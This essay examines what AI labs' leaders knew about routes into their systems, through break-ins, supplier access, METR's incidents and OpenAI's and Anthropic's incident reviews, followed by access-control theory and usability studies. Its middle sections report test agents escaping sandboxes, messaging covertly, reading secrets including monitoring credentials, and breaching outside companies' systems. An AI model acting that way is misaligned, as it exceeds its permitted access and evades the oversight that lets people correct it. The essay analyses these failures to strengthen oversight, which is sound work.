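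Infobae concludes that each lab is effectively two companies, one that guards the models closely and another that handles payroll and meetings with the same tools as any ordinary business. In its view, the intruders all got into the second company but failed to get into the first. Infobae describes the second company well, but there is little evidence of how secure the first one is. Hacktron stopped by choice, not because OpenAI's defences blocked it. Cathedral's failed attempts to break into Anthropic's own software are slightly better evidence of strong security, although a state agency could put in far more effort than one team did in a few days.

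### What a successful break-in can prove

A successful break-in proves that a route existed on that day, but it doesn't show how many other routes there were, how long this one had been open, or how many capable teams had tried and failed. Security firms rarely publicise searches that find nothing. These two break-ins can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is easier to enter, let alone how either compares with Google DeepMind or xAI.

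Security firms also profit when the victim is famous. Hacktron's *メディア*, its Japanese press page, lists more than two dozen news reports about the OpenAI break-in from the second half of September alone. OpenAI later made Hacktron a partner, with a priority on testing connections to outside services, according to Zhang in *Partnering with OpenAI*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), OpenAI announced on 2 November that it would also work with Cathedral. This was a week after the Post's story. Cathedral already had contracts with three federal agencies and a valuation of $1.4 billion.

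This gives both firms a reason to exaggerate what they could have done next. It casts much less doubt on what they did, because OpenAI paid a bounty for its flaw and Anthropic confirmed the access. Small bounties make the problem worse, because if a finding earns $6,500 from the lab and weeks of free advertising from the press, the finder will put more effort into publicity.

Testers with no commercial interest can produce more reliable evidence. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the centre at first thought were useless to an attacker. The centre later combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. This is an actual success rate, but only for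 one attack on one product. Nobody has published an equivalent rate for a lab's internal systems, which would require a tester to try many routes and report the failures as well.

### Supplier access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting labs' internal models, says this happened on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to selected organisations. The essay doesn't say who the users were or what they did with the model. They may be the data-labelling contractors who, as Anthropic later disclosed, misused a key. If so, the two reports describe the same incident.

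When a lab gives a supplier access, it approves the company, but the supplier usually decides which people do the work. Suppose a lab issues one account to a data-labelling firm, which shares it among 40 workers and a subcontractor with 25 more. The lab's permission list shows one entry, but 65 people can use the account, as can anyone who breaks into either firm. When one of the 65 resigns, the lab's personnel department has no reason to hear about it, so nobody at the lab changes the password. The lab could require a separate account for each worker, but it would then have to keep 65 names current and would still depend on the supplier to report who had left.

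Business software can also expose a lab's information, even if the lab hasn't deliberately given the supplier's staff access. A program that schedules interviews may need to read calendars, and one that summarises sales calls needs the recordings. A flaw in the program can give an intruder whatever it is allowed to read. A supplier's set-up can also extend what a lab's models can reach. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got onto the internet while working in or with an outside company's test environment, and had then entered three other organisations' systems.

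### METR's two incidents

METR, the nonprofit with the detailed confidentiality policy, had two security incidents in the spring of 2026 and published an account of them in August (METR, 2026). METR sells no security services and the incidents were embarrassing to it, so its account is easier to trust than a vendor's.

In March a METR researcher set up a small web application to run AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had no access to sensitive material and had put the application behind a Google login. But an AI had written much of the code, which contained a fault that switched the login off without warning. For several days anyone on the internet could use the application, and the server held a key to METR's account for public AI models. An attacker took the key and over three weeks used about $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR.

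METR's permission records would have listed the researcher as allowed to use the key, but they wouldn't have listed a personal server or the strangers who could reach it. METR requires approved devices and keeps central logs, but neither measure covers a machine outside its systems.

The theft lasted so long partly because heavy use looked normal. METR often runs very large tests and was used to strange error messages from the models' developers. It paid nothing for the credits, so no alarming bill arrived, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Once staff realised that the extra use didn't come from any test, they traced it to the server, cancelled the researcher's access and replaced the credentials. METR now reviews applications before researchers make them public and has stricter rules about keeping its keys on outside machines.

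The second incident began in early May with a tip that criminals were targeting METR, possibly to get access to frontier models. While the criminals probed METR's public systems, METR accidentally put a faulty search tool online. The tool was meant to show only published test results, but a bug could give access to a database of unpublished ones. Somebody had mistakenly stored some output from sensitive models in that database, which METR believed held nothing sensitive. Anyone checking who could read the database would have relied on its label, which wrongly marked it as not sensitive.

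When METR received the tip, it shut down nearly all its public services, including this tool. It put the tool back online a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool down again and paid a bounty. The criminals had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

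OpenAI now has AI models search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Such a search might well have found the link between the forum and the monorepo. It would be less likely to find a researcher's personal server, because the company first has to know the server exists. METR suspects its attacker found the application by looking through newly registered websites, which didn't depend on METR's list of its own machines.

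## What incident reviews show about leaders' knowledge

The best public evidence of whether anyone inside a lab already knew about a route into its systems comes from the reviews labs write after something goes wrong. Break-ins by outsiders can't show this, but reviewers can read internal alerts and ask colleagues what they knew at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a fairly detailed review in 2026.

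OpenAI reviewed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered another company's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises a 38-page technical report that OpenAI released the same day, 26 August.

### Who knew what at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, when it noticed agents using the internet without permission. It also saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether its members told anyone else.

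On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability and found that agents were using the shared service to leave messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Late on 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working, and the next day responders found evidence of an administrator-level compromise. They shut the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders may not have known about the messages, or they may have heard of them without understanding why they mattered.

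| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use the internet without permission | One team saw it |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call responders found the message board and advised against a halt |
| 5 July | Responders find an administrator-level compromise | Their leaders did not know about the messages or did not grasp their importance |
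| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody knew |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI knew of the break-in but not of its own part in it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads to an investigation | Responders connected the agents with the break-in |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face therefore had a clue that OpenAI's staff had lacked while their agents were inside Hugging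 Face.

The 27 June alert shows the most about how knowledge moved inside the company. Security responders had already identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders of incident response still didn't understand it. Distance between researchers and security staff doesn't explain this, because security staff already had the information.

The explanation may be innocent. A test of hacking ability should produce activity that looks like hacking, so the on-call staff may have thought the alert meant the test was working. METR similarly mistook a thief's heavy use of its account for its own experiments. The responders on 5 July also had a broken service to restore. OpenAI adds that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

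The on-call staff's reasons remain unpublished. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report includes no reasoning from its employees. That reasoning would help readers tell whether the staff misjudged the danger, had not heard about the May observations, or doubted their authority to stop a test.

OpenAI also doesn't name the leaders. They could have been incident managers several levels below Dane Stuckey, the head of security. The review doesn't cover what Stuckey or Sam Altman knew before 20 July, so it is much better evidence about the people running the response than about the company's top executives.

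### Three failures of knowledge

Leaders can be wrong about what a person or program could access, and about what it has already accessed. They can also be unaware of something that others in the company know. Tracing effective access helps identify possible routes, and reading the logs helps identify past activity, but neither helps leaders much if the results don't reach them.

OpenAI staff believed the test agents had no open route to the internet. The company says in its defence that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and that the agents got out through a combination of previously unknown flaws in another company's software. This is a good defence for the period before late May, because nobody can list a route that depends on an undiscovered flaw.

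The defence is weaker for the following weeks, because once staff had seen agents on the internet, the earlier tests of the sandbox were no longer good evidence that it worked. The agents later escaped through a separate flaw, so fixing the one they had used in May wouldn't have been enough. But leaders who understood that agents kept trying to get out through the same service might have kept the tests off until they had replaced that service. The defence also doesn't cover the first messages, because the agents sent those with an ordinary login that OpenAI had given them, in a way OpenAI hadn't expected.

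The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. One of the flaws they used that day was already public. Probably no one at OpenAI would have listed test agents among those able to read the secrets.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives a broader reason in *The Defender's Window*, where he writes that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". What an agent can reach depends partly on its skill, so a record of access that was right for one model may be wrong for the next, even if permissions haven't changed.

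OpenAI's staff also failed to see what the agents were doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but had not used it on these tests.

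OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on large training runs and on agents its staff used internally. It considered these the highest risk because they can combine capable models with tools and access to sensitive systems. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system needs about 20% as much as the work it monitors. A company has to choose where to use that computing power, but giving less monitoring to tests that measure hacking ability with some safeguards switched off was a poor choice.

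OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had in place by late August, which it had expanded after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. The test continued after the 27 June alert, even though that alert had reached the right kind of people two weeks before the breach.

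There is therefore evidence of all three failures at OpenAI. It is strongest for the failure to pass on what staff already knew, because the company admits this even though it looks bad. Better maps of access would have helped with the unknown routes, but by late May the company needed somebody to connect the reports it already had. Some staff had been warning about OpenAI's security for years, so this may not have been the only time that information didn't lead to a decision.

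### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic staff began searching for similar cases in transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from tests of hacking ability. They stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic writes that by the next day they had found all three intrusions that it disclosed on 30 July. The company could reach only two of the three victims at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

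In August, Anthropic found a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January. Anthropic says it ran the scan as a wider search after finding this case, and that the scan turned up the same four cases and nothing else as serious. The headline suggests instead that the scan uncovered the intrusions.

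Software searched all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of the 481 million would need about 4,000 working years. The method is sensible, but it relies on the first search picking up the signs and on a model judging what other models did.

An outside partner had built the environments for all four tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's staff were therefore wrong about what the models could reach, and for up to seven months they didn't know what one model had reached. They had the transcript during that time, just as Google had logs of Linwei Ding's copying for months before anyone searched them.

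| Failure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what models could reach | Staff trusted a sandbox with undiscovered flaws | Staff believed the partner's test environment was offline |
| Not knowing what models had reached | Staff recognised the intrusion about a week after it ended | Staff found the January case in August |
| Knowledge that did not reach the person deciding | Observations in May and June did not inform the response on 5 July | No publicly reported case |

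The last row doesn't prove that information moves better at Anthropic. Anthropic says nobody had discovered the January intrusion before August, so staff had nothing to pass on. OpenAI's staff noticed more at the time, so they had information that could get lost.

Anthropic's lapse with its biological-weapons filters also left it unable to see earlier activity. The Next Web reports that the setting responsible was meant only for internal use.

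Meta has disclosed that one of its models also hacked a real system during testing. European law requires companies to report serious AI incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt notice when a model gets around security controls. As The Next Web points out, these duties begin only once a company knows about an incident. A lab that never searches its old transcripts will have less to report than one that does, which discourages searching, so a reporting law may need to require some.

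### What a company leaves out of its own review

A company that writes its own incident review decides which period to cover, whose decisions to explain and what to put in the summary. OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face incident mentions the observation in late May but omits the 27 June alert, which appears only in the technical report, so people who read only the summary may not learn of it. The alert is arguably more embarrassing than the observation, because security staff investigated it and let the test continue.

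METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but METR's report gives good evidence only of what the agents did, and very little of what OpenAI's leaders knew. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the observation in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were also outside the scope. The company could redact anything that wasn't public, although METR reports that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR acknowledges having considered that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, but says it stands by its conclusions.

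In July OpenAI (2026) announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review and that the company was working with CrowdStrike, a large security firm. According to the technical report, CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way because it can help them keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. CrowdStrike may know much more about who knew what than OpenAI has published.

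A court or regulator may eventually obtain more evidence of what leaders knew. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the same week as the review, and that other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Messages between the on-call staff and their managers would be better evidence than any summary. OpenAI also has a reason to word its public account cautiously, because it may have to hand those messages over.

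Later disclosures showed that the review did not cover everything OpenAI's agents had done. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged another episode it had not made public, in which agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had just reported finding about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month the company said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer involving US government websites, and paused training for the second time in three months. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information. They were separate from the Hugging Face incident, so leaving them out of that review wasn't necessarily misleading.

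OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing facts that don't help its case with regulators. Outsiders might otherwise never have heard about the team in May or the decision on 27 June. Readers can reasonably believe these admissions and still assume that the full record contains more warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. To find out who knew what, those researchers would need to interview staff and read their messages as well as study the models.

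### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's fixes partly address the failure to pass knowledge on. Under its new rules, the most severe monitoring alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together, at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued, apparently because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

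The timings on 19 July suggest how much the rule could matter. That day's alert came at 12:03 universal time, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. The agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43. If responders had paused the tests at 12:33, they might have prevented this. (The rule might not have applied, though, because it covers alerts from the software that reads models' reasoning, and a different tool raised this one.)

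OpenAI is also writing down which teams must take part in a response, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The need to settle these points, even at a company of its size, suggests that some of the people who had the relevant facts in July may not have known whether the decision was theirs. Each pause under the new rule also interrupts expensive research, so managers will be tempted to raise the alert threshold if most alerts turn out to be false.

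### Security flaws without an owner

OpenAI also tried to find out what its systems exposed. It called an internal "code red" and brought more than 250 people into a security sprint covering over 100 service areas. The work took priority over everything except critical business operations. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August, probably as part of this effort. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes a smaller commitment, in which OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time.

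OpenAI's teams began by making an inventory of the company's systems, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the inventory was complete. Someone also had to work out which team was responsible for each flaw, and at first this meant asking around. OpenAI then gave its AI agents information about services and their owners so that the agents could send each problem to the right team, with people handling the unclear cases. OpenAI calls the new process a Defense Factory and presents "Every finding has a verified owner" as one of its benefits. It reports that teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments.

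If the sprint had produced 1,000 findings, 94 would have had no team that accepted them. OpenAI hasn't published the real total. Some of the unaccepted findings may be harmless, for example if the software picked the wrong team or if two teams share a system and disagree about who should repair it. Others may involve systems that nobody understands.

When a security finding has no owner, the company knows about a flaw but doesn't know who can explain the system that contains it. Suppose a scan finds an old program that can read a store of research data. The engineer who wrote it has left, and her team has since split in two. The security staff can see the permission but can't tell whether anything still needs it. Removing it may stop a training run, but an intruder may use it if it stays. Nobody receives the program's alerts, so nobody would notice strange behaviour. A head of security could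 have a complete list of such flaws and still not know what most of them put at risk.

If anything, the 90.6% figure also overstates how well the company knows its own systems, because it leaves out flaws on servers the company has forgotten. A team may accept a finding because the software assigned it to them, even if they know little about the system. OpenAI notes in its description of the process that assigning an issue to a team doesn't mean the team has acknowledged it.

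The sprint exposed another gap in what staff knew. Engineers had approved fixes and added them to the code, but follow-up checks showed that some had not reached all of the running systems. A manager reading the list of completed fixes would have thought those flaws were gone. OpenAI now retests fixes after deploying them.

Researchers from Cathedral will join the next sprint, which OpenAI announced on 2 November. Outsiders help because they don't share the staff's assumptions about which systems connect. Each system on Hacktron's route, from the help forum to the employee's coding agent, could have had a conscientious owner who fixed every flaw assigned to them, without anyone being responsible for the whole route.

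## Theory and experiments on who can reach what

Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have been expected to know the whole route from the help forum to the monorepo. A lab with 3,000 employees and 10,000 repositories, folders and databases would have 30 million pairs of employee and resource. Someone who checked one pair a second for access during working hours would need about four years, and by then many of the answers would have changed. Nobody can remember that much, so the more important questions are whether a program can work out the answers and how well people read and set permissions themselves. Computer scientists have worked on both for decades.

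### The access matrix

The standard way to record permissions is the access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. Each row stands for a person or program, each column for a resource, and each cell lists what that person or program may do with that resource. A row shows everything one engineer may open, and a column shows everyone who may open one file.

In an invented lab, Ana writes training code, Ben works on a product, and a test program runs every night.

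| | Training code | Test script | Results folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read, change | None | Read |
| Ben | None | Change | Read |
| Test program | Read | Run | Write |

Two of these permissions are new. One administrator let the test program read the training code to test it. Another let Ben change the test script so that he could add checks for his product. Either permission would be harmless alone, but together they let Ben read the training code, even though his own cell for it is still "None". He can add a line to the script that copies the code into the results folder, then read it there the next morning.

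A reviewer who reads down the training-code column will find Ana and the test program, but not Ben. To find him, she has to check who controls the test program, then who controls those people's accounts and tools, and so on until she finds no one new.

### Why no procedure works for every system

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a single procedure could settle such questions for every system. In their model, a system has an access matrix and a fixed list of commands that change it. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes users and files. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give a friend permission to read it.

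They then ask whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it, which they call the safety question. A right counts even if the same command immediately removes it, because a moment is long enough to copy a file. Anyone asking the question must also leave trusted people out of the matrix. Otherwise the answer is nearly always yes, since an owner can give her own file to anybody.

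Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the safety question correctly for every system. Their proof relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on a long strip of cells, each holding one symbol, and reads one cell at a time. Depending on the symbol it reads and its current state, the machine writes a new symbol, changes state and moves one cell left or right. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s had shown that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

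The three authors built an access system that imitates any Turing machine:

- Each cell of the strip becomes a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- A user holds a right that stands for the symbol in its cell.
- One user also holds a right that stands for the machine's current state, which marks the cell the machine is looking at.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that swaps these rights, and creates a new user if the machine moves past the end of the strip.

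In this system, somebody gains the right that stands for the final state if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could answer every safety question could therefore tell, for every machine, whether it finishes, which is impossible. A faster computer or a more capable AI would not help, because the proof covers every procedure anyone could write.

### What the proof leaves possible

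The theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given system is safe, but a person can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this with the grammars of programming languages. No procedure can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet designers routinely write grammars they can prove are unambiguous.

The proof also assumes a system that can keep creating users without limit. A real company has limited storage, so a program could in principle try every possible matrix, but that may take far too long. The paper shows that even for systems that can't create anything new, the safety question is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves it quickly in every case.

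The question is easier to answer when each command can make only one change, and the 1976 paper gives a procedure for such systems. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the paper's analysis of how hard this case is and offered a correction. These systems have little practical use because a command can't both create a file and make its creator the owner, which takes two changes.

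Jones, Lipton and Snyder published a more useful result in the same year. According to the chapter *Foundational Results* in Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security*, they described a system whose safety a program can check in time proportional to the system's size. In this kind of model, called take-grant, people, programs and files are points, and arrows between them show rights. Someone with the "take" right over a program can acquire any right the program has, and someone with the "grant" right can pass on their own rights. Ben's permission to change the test script amounts to a "take" right, because the program carries out whatever instructions the script contains. A checker would follow the arrow from Ben to the test program and then the one from the program to the training code.

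A lab can't use the theorem as an excuse for not knowing who can open its code, because the theorem is about everything that might ever happen under arbitrary rules. A head of security mostly wants to know who can reach a repository now, and a computer can work that out quickly if somebody has recorded all the arrows, including the one from Ben to the script. The practical difficulty is getting a complete record.

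### What cloud tools can check

The large cloud companies sell tools that do part of this work. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, for instance, translates access rules into logical formulas and checks whether any request from outside a company's accounts could succeed. This is more thorough than trying a few logins because it covers every possible request under those rules. Other tools follow chains of permissions. BloodHound, which is free, maps these chains in Microsoft's directory systems, and both defenders and intruders use it.

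Such tools are reliable only about the systems they can read. An analyser of cloud rules can prove that the rules let no outsider open a storage area, but not that nobody has left the area's password in a chat message. In the invented lab, it might miss Ben's route if the training code were in Amazon's cloud and the test script on GitHub, because each system's report would be correct but neither would show the route.

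Finding excess access is also easier than removing it. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* says Amazon's tool identifies unused permissions well, but points out that staff still have to decide which ones they can safely delete. It says the clean-up takes months, though a query takes only seconds. Sonrai sells software that automates the removal, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. But OpenAI's staff had a similar problem when they looked for the owners of flaws in the summer of 2026.

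### The arithmetic of smaller groups

A lab that can't trace every route to a secret can still lower the risk of a leak by telling fewer people. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it that year is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 people and 39% for 500. Over five years, these figures rise to about 22% and 92%. The 0.1% is invented because nobody has published a real rate for any lab.

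This is the basic case for compartmentalisation, but it applies to one secret at a time. When a lab has several secrets, dividing them among staff may not make leaks rarer, but it makes each leak less damaging. In a hypothetical lab with 500 researchers and ten secrets, if everyone knows all ten, there is a 39% chance each year that somebody leaks, and the leaker could reveal all ten. If the lab divides the researchers into ten groups of 50 with one secret each, the chance that somebody leaks is still 39%, but each leaker can reveal only one secret. If leakers reveal everything they know, the expected loss falls from about four secrets a year to about half of one.

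The benefit also depends on effective access. If a project has 50 approved members but another 100 people can reach its files through routes that nobody has listed, the chance of a leak is 14%, nearly three times the chance calculated from the approved members alone.

However, people don't really leak independently. If the main danger is an intruder in a chat system that all the members use, as in OpenAI's 2023 breach, shrinking the group from 500 members to 50 does little to reduce the risk. Leaks may also come in clusters, because a controversial decision can anger dozens of people in the same week.

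Some people are also more likely to leak than others. Suppose that ten of the 500 researchers each have a 4% chance of leaking, perhaps because they are about to join a rival, and that each of the others has a 0.02% chance. The average is still about 0.1% and the total risk is still about 40%. But a group of 50 that contains none of the ten has a 1% chance of a leak, while a group of 50 that contains all of them has a 34% chance. The choice of members can therefore matter far more than the size of the group, but a lab usually can't tell in advance which ten to leave out.

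Members of a small group may also be more careful, because they know that investigators would have only 50 suspects. But they may resent being shut out of everyone else's work.

The harm to research is harder to put into a formula. If one group spends two months discovering that a method fails and three others, unaware of this, each assign four people to the same idea for two months, the lab loses two years of a researcher's time. It also loses the chance that someone in another group would have seen what was wrong. Staff also work around barriers: people who can't share a file through the approved system tend to email it, which creates a copy that the permission list doesn't cover. A strict system that drives staff to email could therefore leave more people able to read a secret than a looser one would, with a worse record of who they are.

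My own reading of the sums would be cautious.

Restricting access to a small group works well for a few secrets that are valuable, stable and useful to few people, such as the weights of a finished model. It works less well for research methods, because a method is most valuable to a lab when many of its teams can use it.

### Experiments on reading and setting permissions

People still set the permissions and interpret the results, even if software does the tracing. In 2005 Roy Maxion and Robert Reeder compared how people handled Windows file permissions using the standard window and a redesigned one that showed the combined effect of the rules. The standard window lists rules one at a time, so users have to work out how the rules interact.

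Reeder and others later tried a more radical design, a coloured grid much like an access matrix, with people along one side and files along the other. A green square means the person can open the file, and a red one means they can't. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of the grid on 36 people. Course slides by Endert (2009), *Visualization*, describe them as engineering undergraduates without experience as administrators.

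The gap was widest on the hard tasks. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009), a talk by one of the researchers, reports that in a small system, 17% of people using the Windows display correctly answered a complex question about existing permissions, compared with 94% of those using the grid. When rules conflicted in a complicated way, nobody succeeded with Windows, compared with 89% with the grid. The two displays worked about equally well for simple changes.

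The grid in that study also settled conflicts between rules differently, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the visual display or the method of settling conflicts had helped. They ran another experiment to separate the two, reported in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009). They gave 54 students from technical subjects about ten minutes' training and asked them to manage the files of an imaginary music department with roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders.

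In one task, a teaching assistant called Jana needs to edit a file, but she belongs to one group that is allowed to open it and another that is forbidden to. In Windows, the rule denying access takes precedence, even if the user adds a rule that allows Jana by name. Under the new method, the more specific rule takes precedence, so a rule about Jana overrides a rule about her group. Eighteen participants used each version of the system, and six of the tasks involved conflicts of this kind.

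| Task | Windows display and rules | Grid with Windows rules | Grid with new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles: keep his access after he joins a barred group | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| Kent: the reverse of Charles's task | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Lance: bar him from everything in a folder | 0% | 39% | 94% |
| Adria: the reverse of Lance's task | 39% | 83% | 61% |
| Jana: let her edit a file that one of her groups can't | 44% | 11% | 89% |
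| Pablo: similar to Jana's task | 39% | 22% | 72% |
| All six | 33% | 42% | 70% |

Participants using ordinary Windows got two-thirds of the tasks wrong. Many thought they had succeeded, because the rule they had just added was on the screen and the list of effective permissions was three clicks away. In Lance's case, all 18 failed a task meant to shut somebody out. An administrator who made the same mistake at a company would tell her manager, and believe, that the person no longer had access.

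A better display alone did not solve the problem. With the grid and the old rules, participants could see that Jana's square was red, but clicking on it did not turn it green, and only 11% found another way. The new rules also had a drawback. In Kent's task, which required a group's refusal to override his personal permissions, half the participants left him with access he should have lost.

The experiment doesn't establish how often professionals make these errors, because the participants were beginners, and the researchers chose tasks that involve conflicts and were testing their own design. Reeder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often such conflicts occur in real work. In the experiment, somebody knew the right answer to every task. Real companies lack that advantage, so an administrator who leaves Lance with access may never find out.

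### Interviews with administrators

For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals who managed access to files or rooms at two universities and three nonprofit organisations. The main difficulty was that one person usually decided who should have access and another set it up. The person who decided typically couldn't see what rules were in place, and the person who set up the rules often didn't know whether they were right.

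Two administrators, whom the researchers call Beth and Sara, were responsible for a department's doors. Every month a colleague sent them a list of everyone who could open each door. They checked the lists once or twice a year and sometimes found people who shouldn't have been on them. At one of the universities, a department's system couldn't produce such a list. Its administrator could look up whether a particular person had access to a particular room, but managers tended to ask only after seeing someone there who they thought didn't belong.

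One man, "Ralf", did understand how all the systems fitted together at his organisation of about 1,200 employees. He asked every colleague to tell him about every change. He said his memory was the most complete documentation the organisation had, and his manager worried about what would happen if he had an accident. "Fred", at one of the universities, had given up on knowing the current state of his file system, because about ten colleagues and many users could change it. He just checked that each new request fitted the university's general policy. When he looked up who owned a folder, the owner had quite often left.

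Ralf's method works only while one person can keep up with the changes. Fred's method can handle growth, but nobody using it could say who has access to what. A frontier lab with thousands of staff is probably too large for Ralf's method, though individual teams may have someone who uses it.

Exceptions made the work harder. Ralf gave each project group a shared folder, and occasionally two members wanted a private one. He resisted because he would have to remember each exception for as long as it lasted. Four of the administrators tried to ban exceptions altogether. The abstract of *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, however, mentions anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much access when someone complains that they can't open a file.

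Old permissions can cause very large losses. Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and the bank hadn't removed the access that came with the old job. They also cite a study of 49 insider attacks, in which 43% of the insiders still had authorised access at the time, although 59% were former employees.

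### How much access people use

Several companies have compared what people are allowed to open with what they actually open. All of them sell products that find or control excess access, so they benefit if the problem looks big, and their data come mostly from organisations that use such products. The most recent large study, Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Oso produced it with Cyera, a data-security company. Veza, which sells identity security, published figures in December 2025 from millions of accounts at large companies. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) drew on more than 150 organisations.

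| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oso | Share of permissions that workers used in 90 days | 4% |
| Oso | The same share among workers who used any permission | 17% |
| Oso | Share of reachable sensitive data that workers opened in 90 days | 9% |
| Sonrai Security | Share of cloud identities with sensitive permissions that used them in 90 days | 8% |
| Veza | Share of accounts that are dormant | 38% |
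| Veza | Share of accounts with live permissions but no owner in staff records | 8% |
| Microsoft | Share of cloud identities that used under 5% of their permissions | Over 90% |

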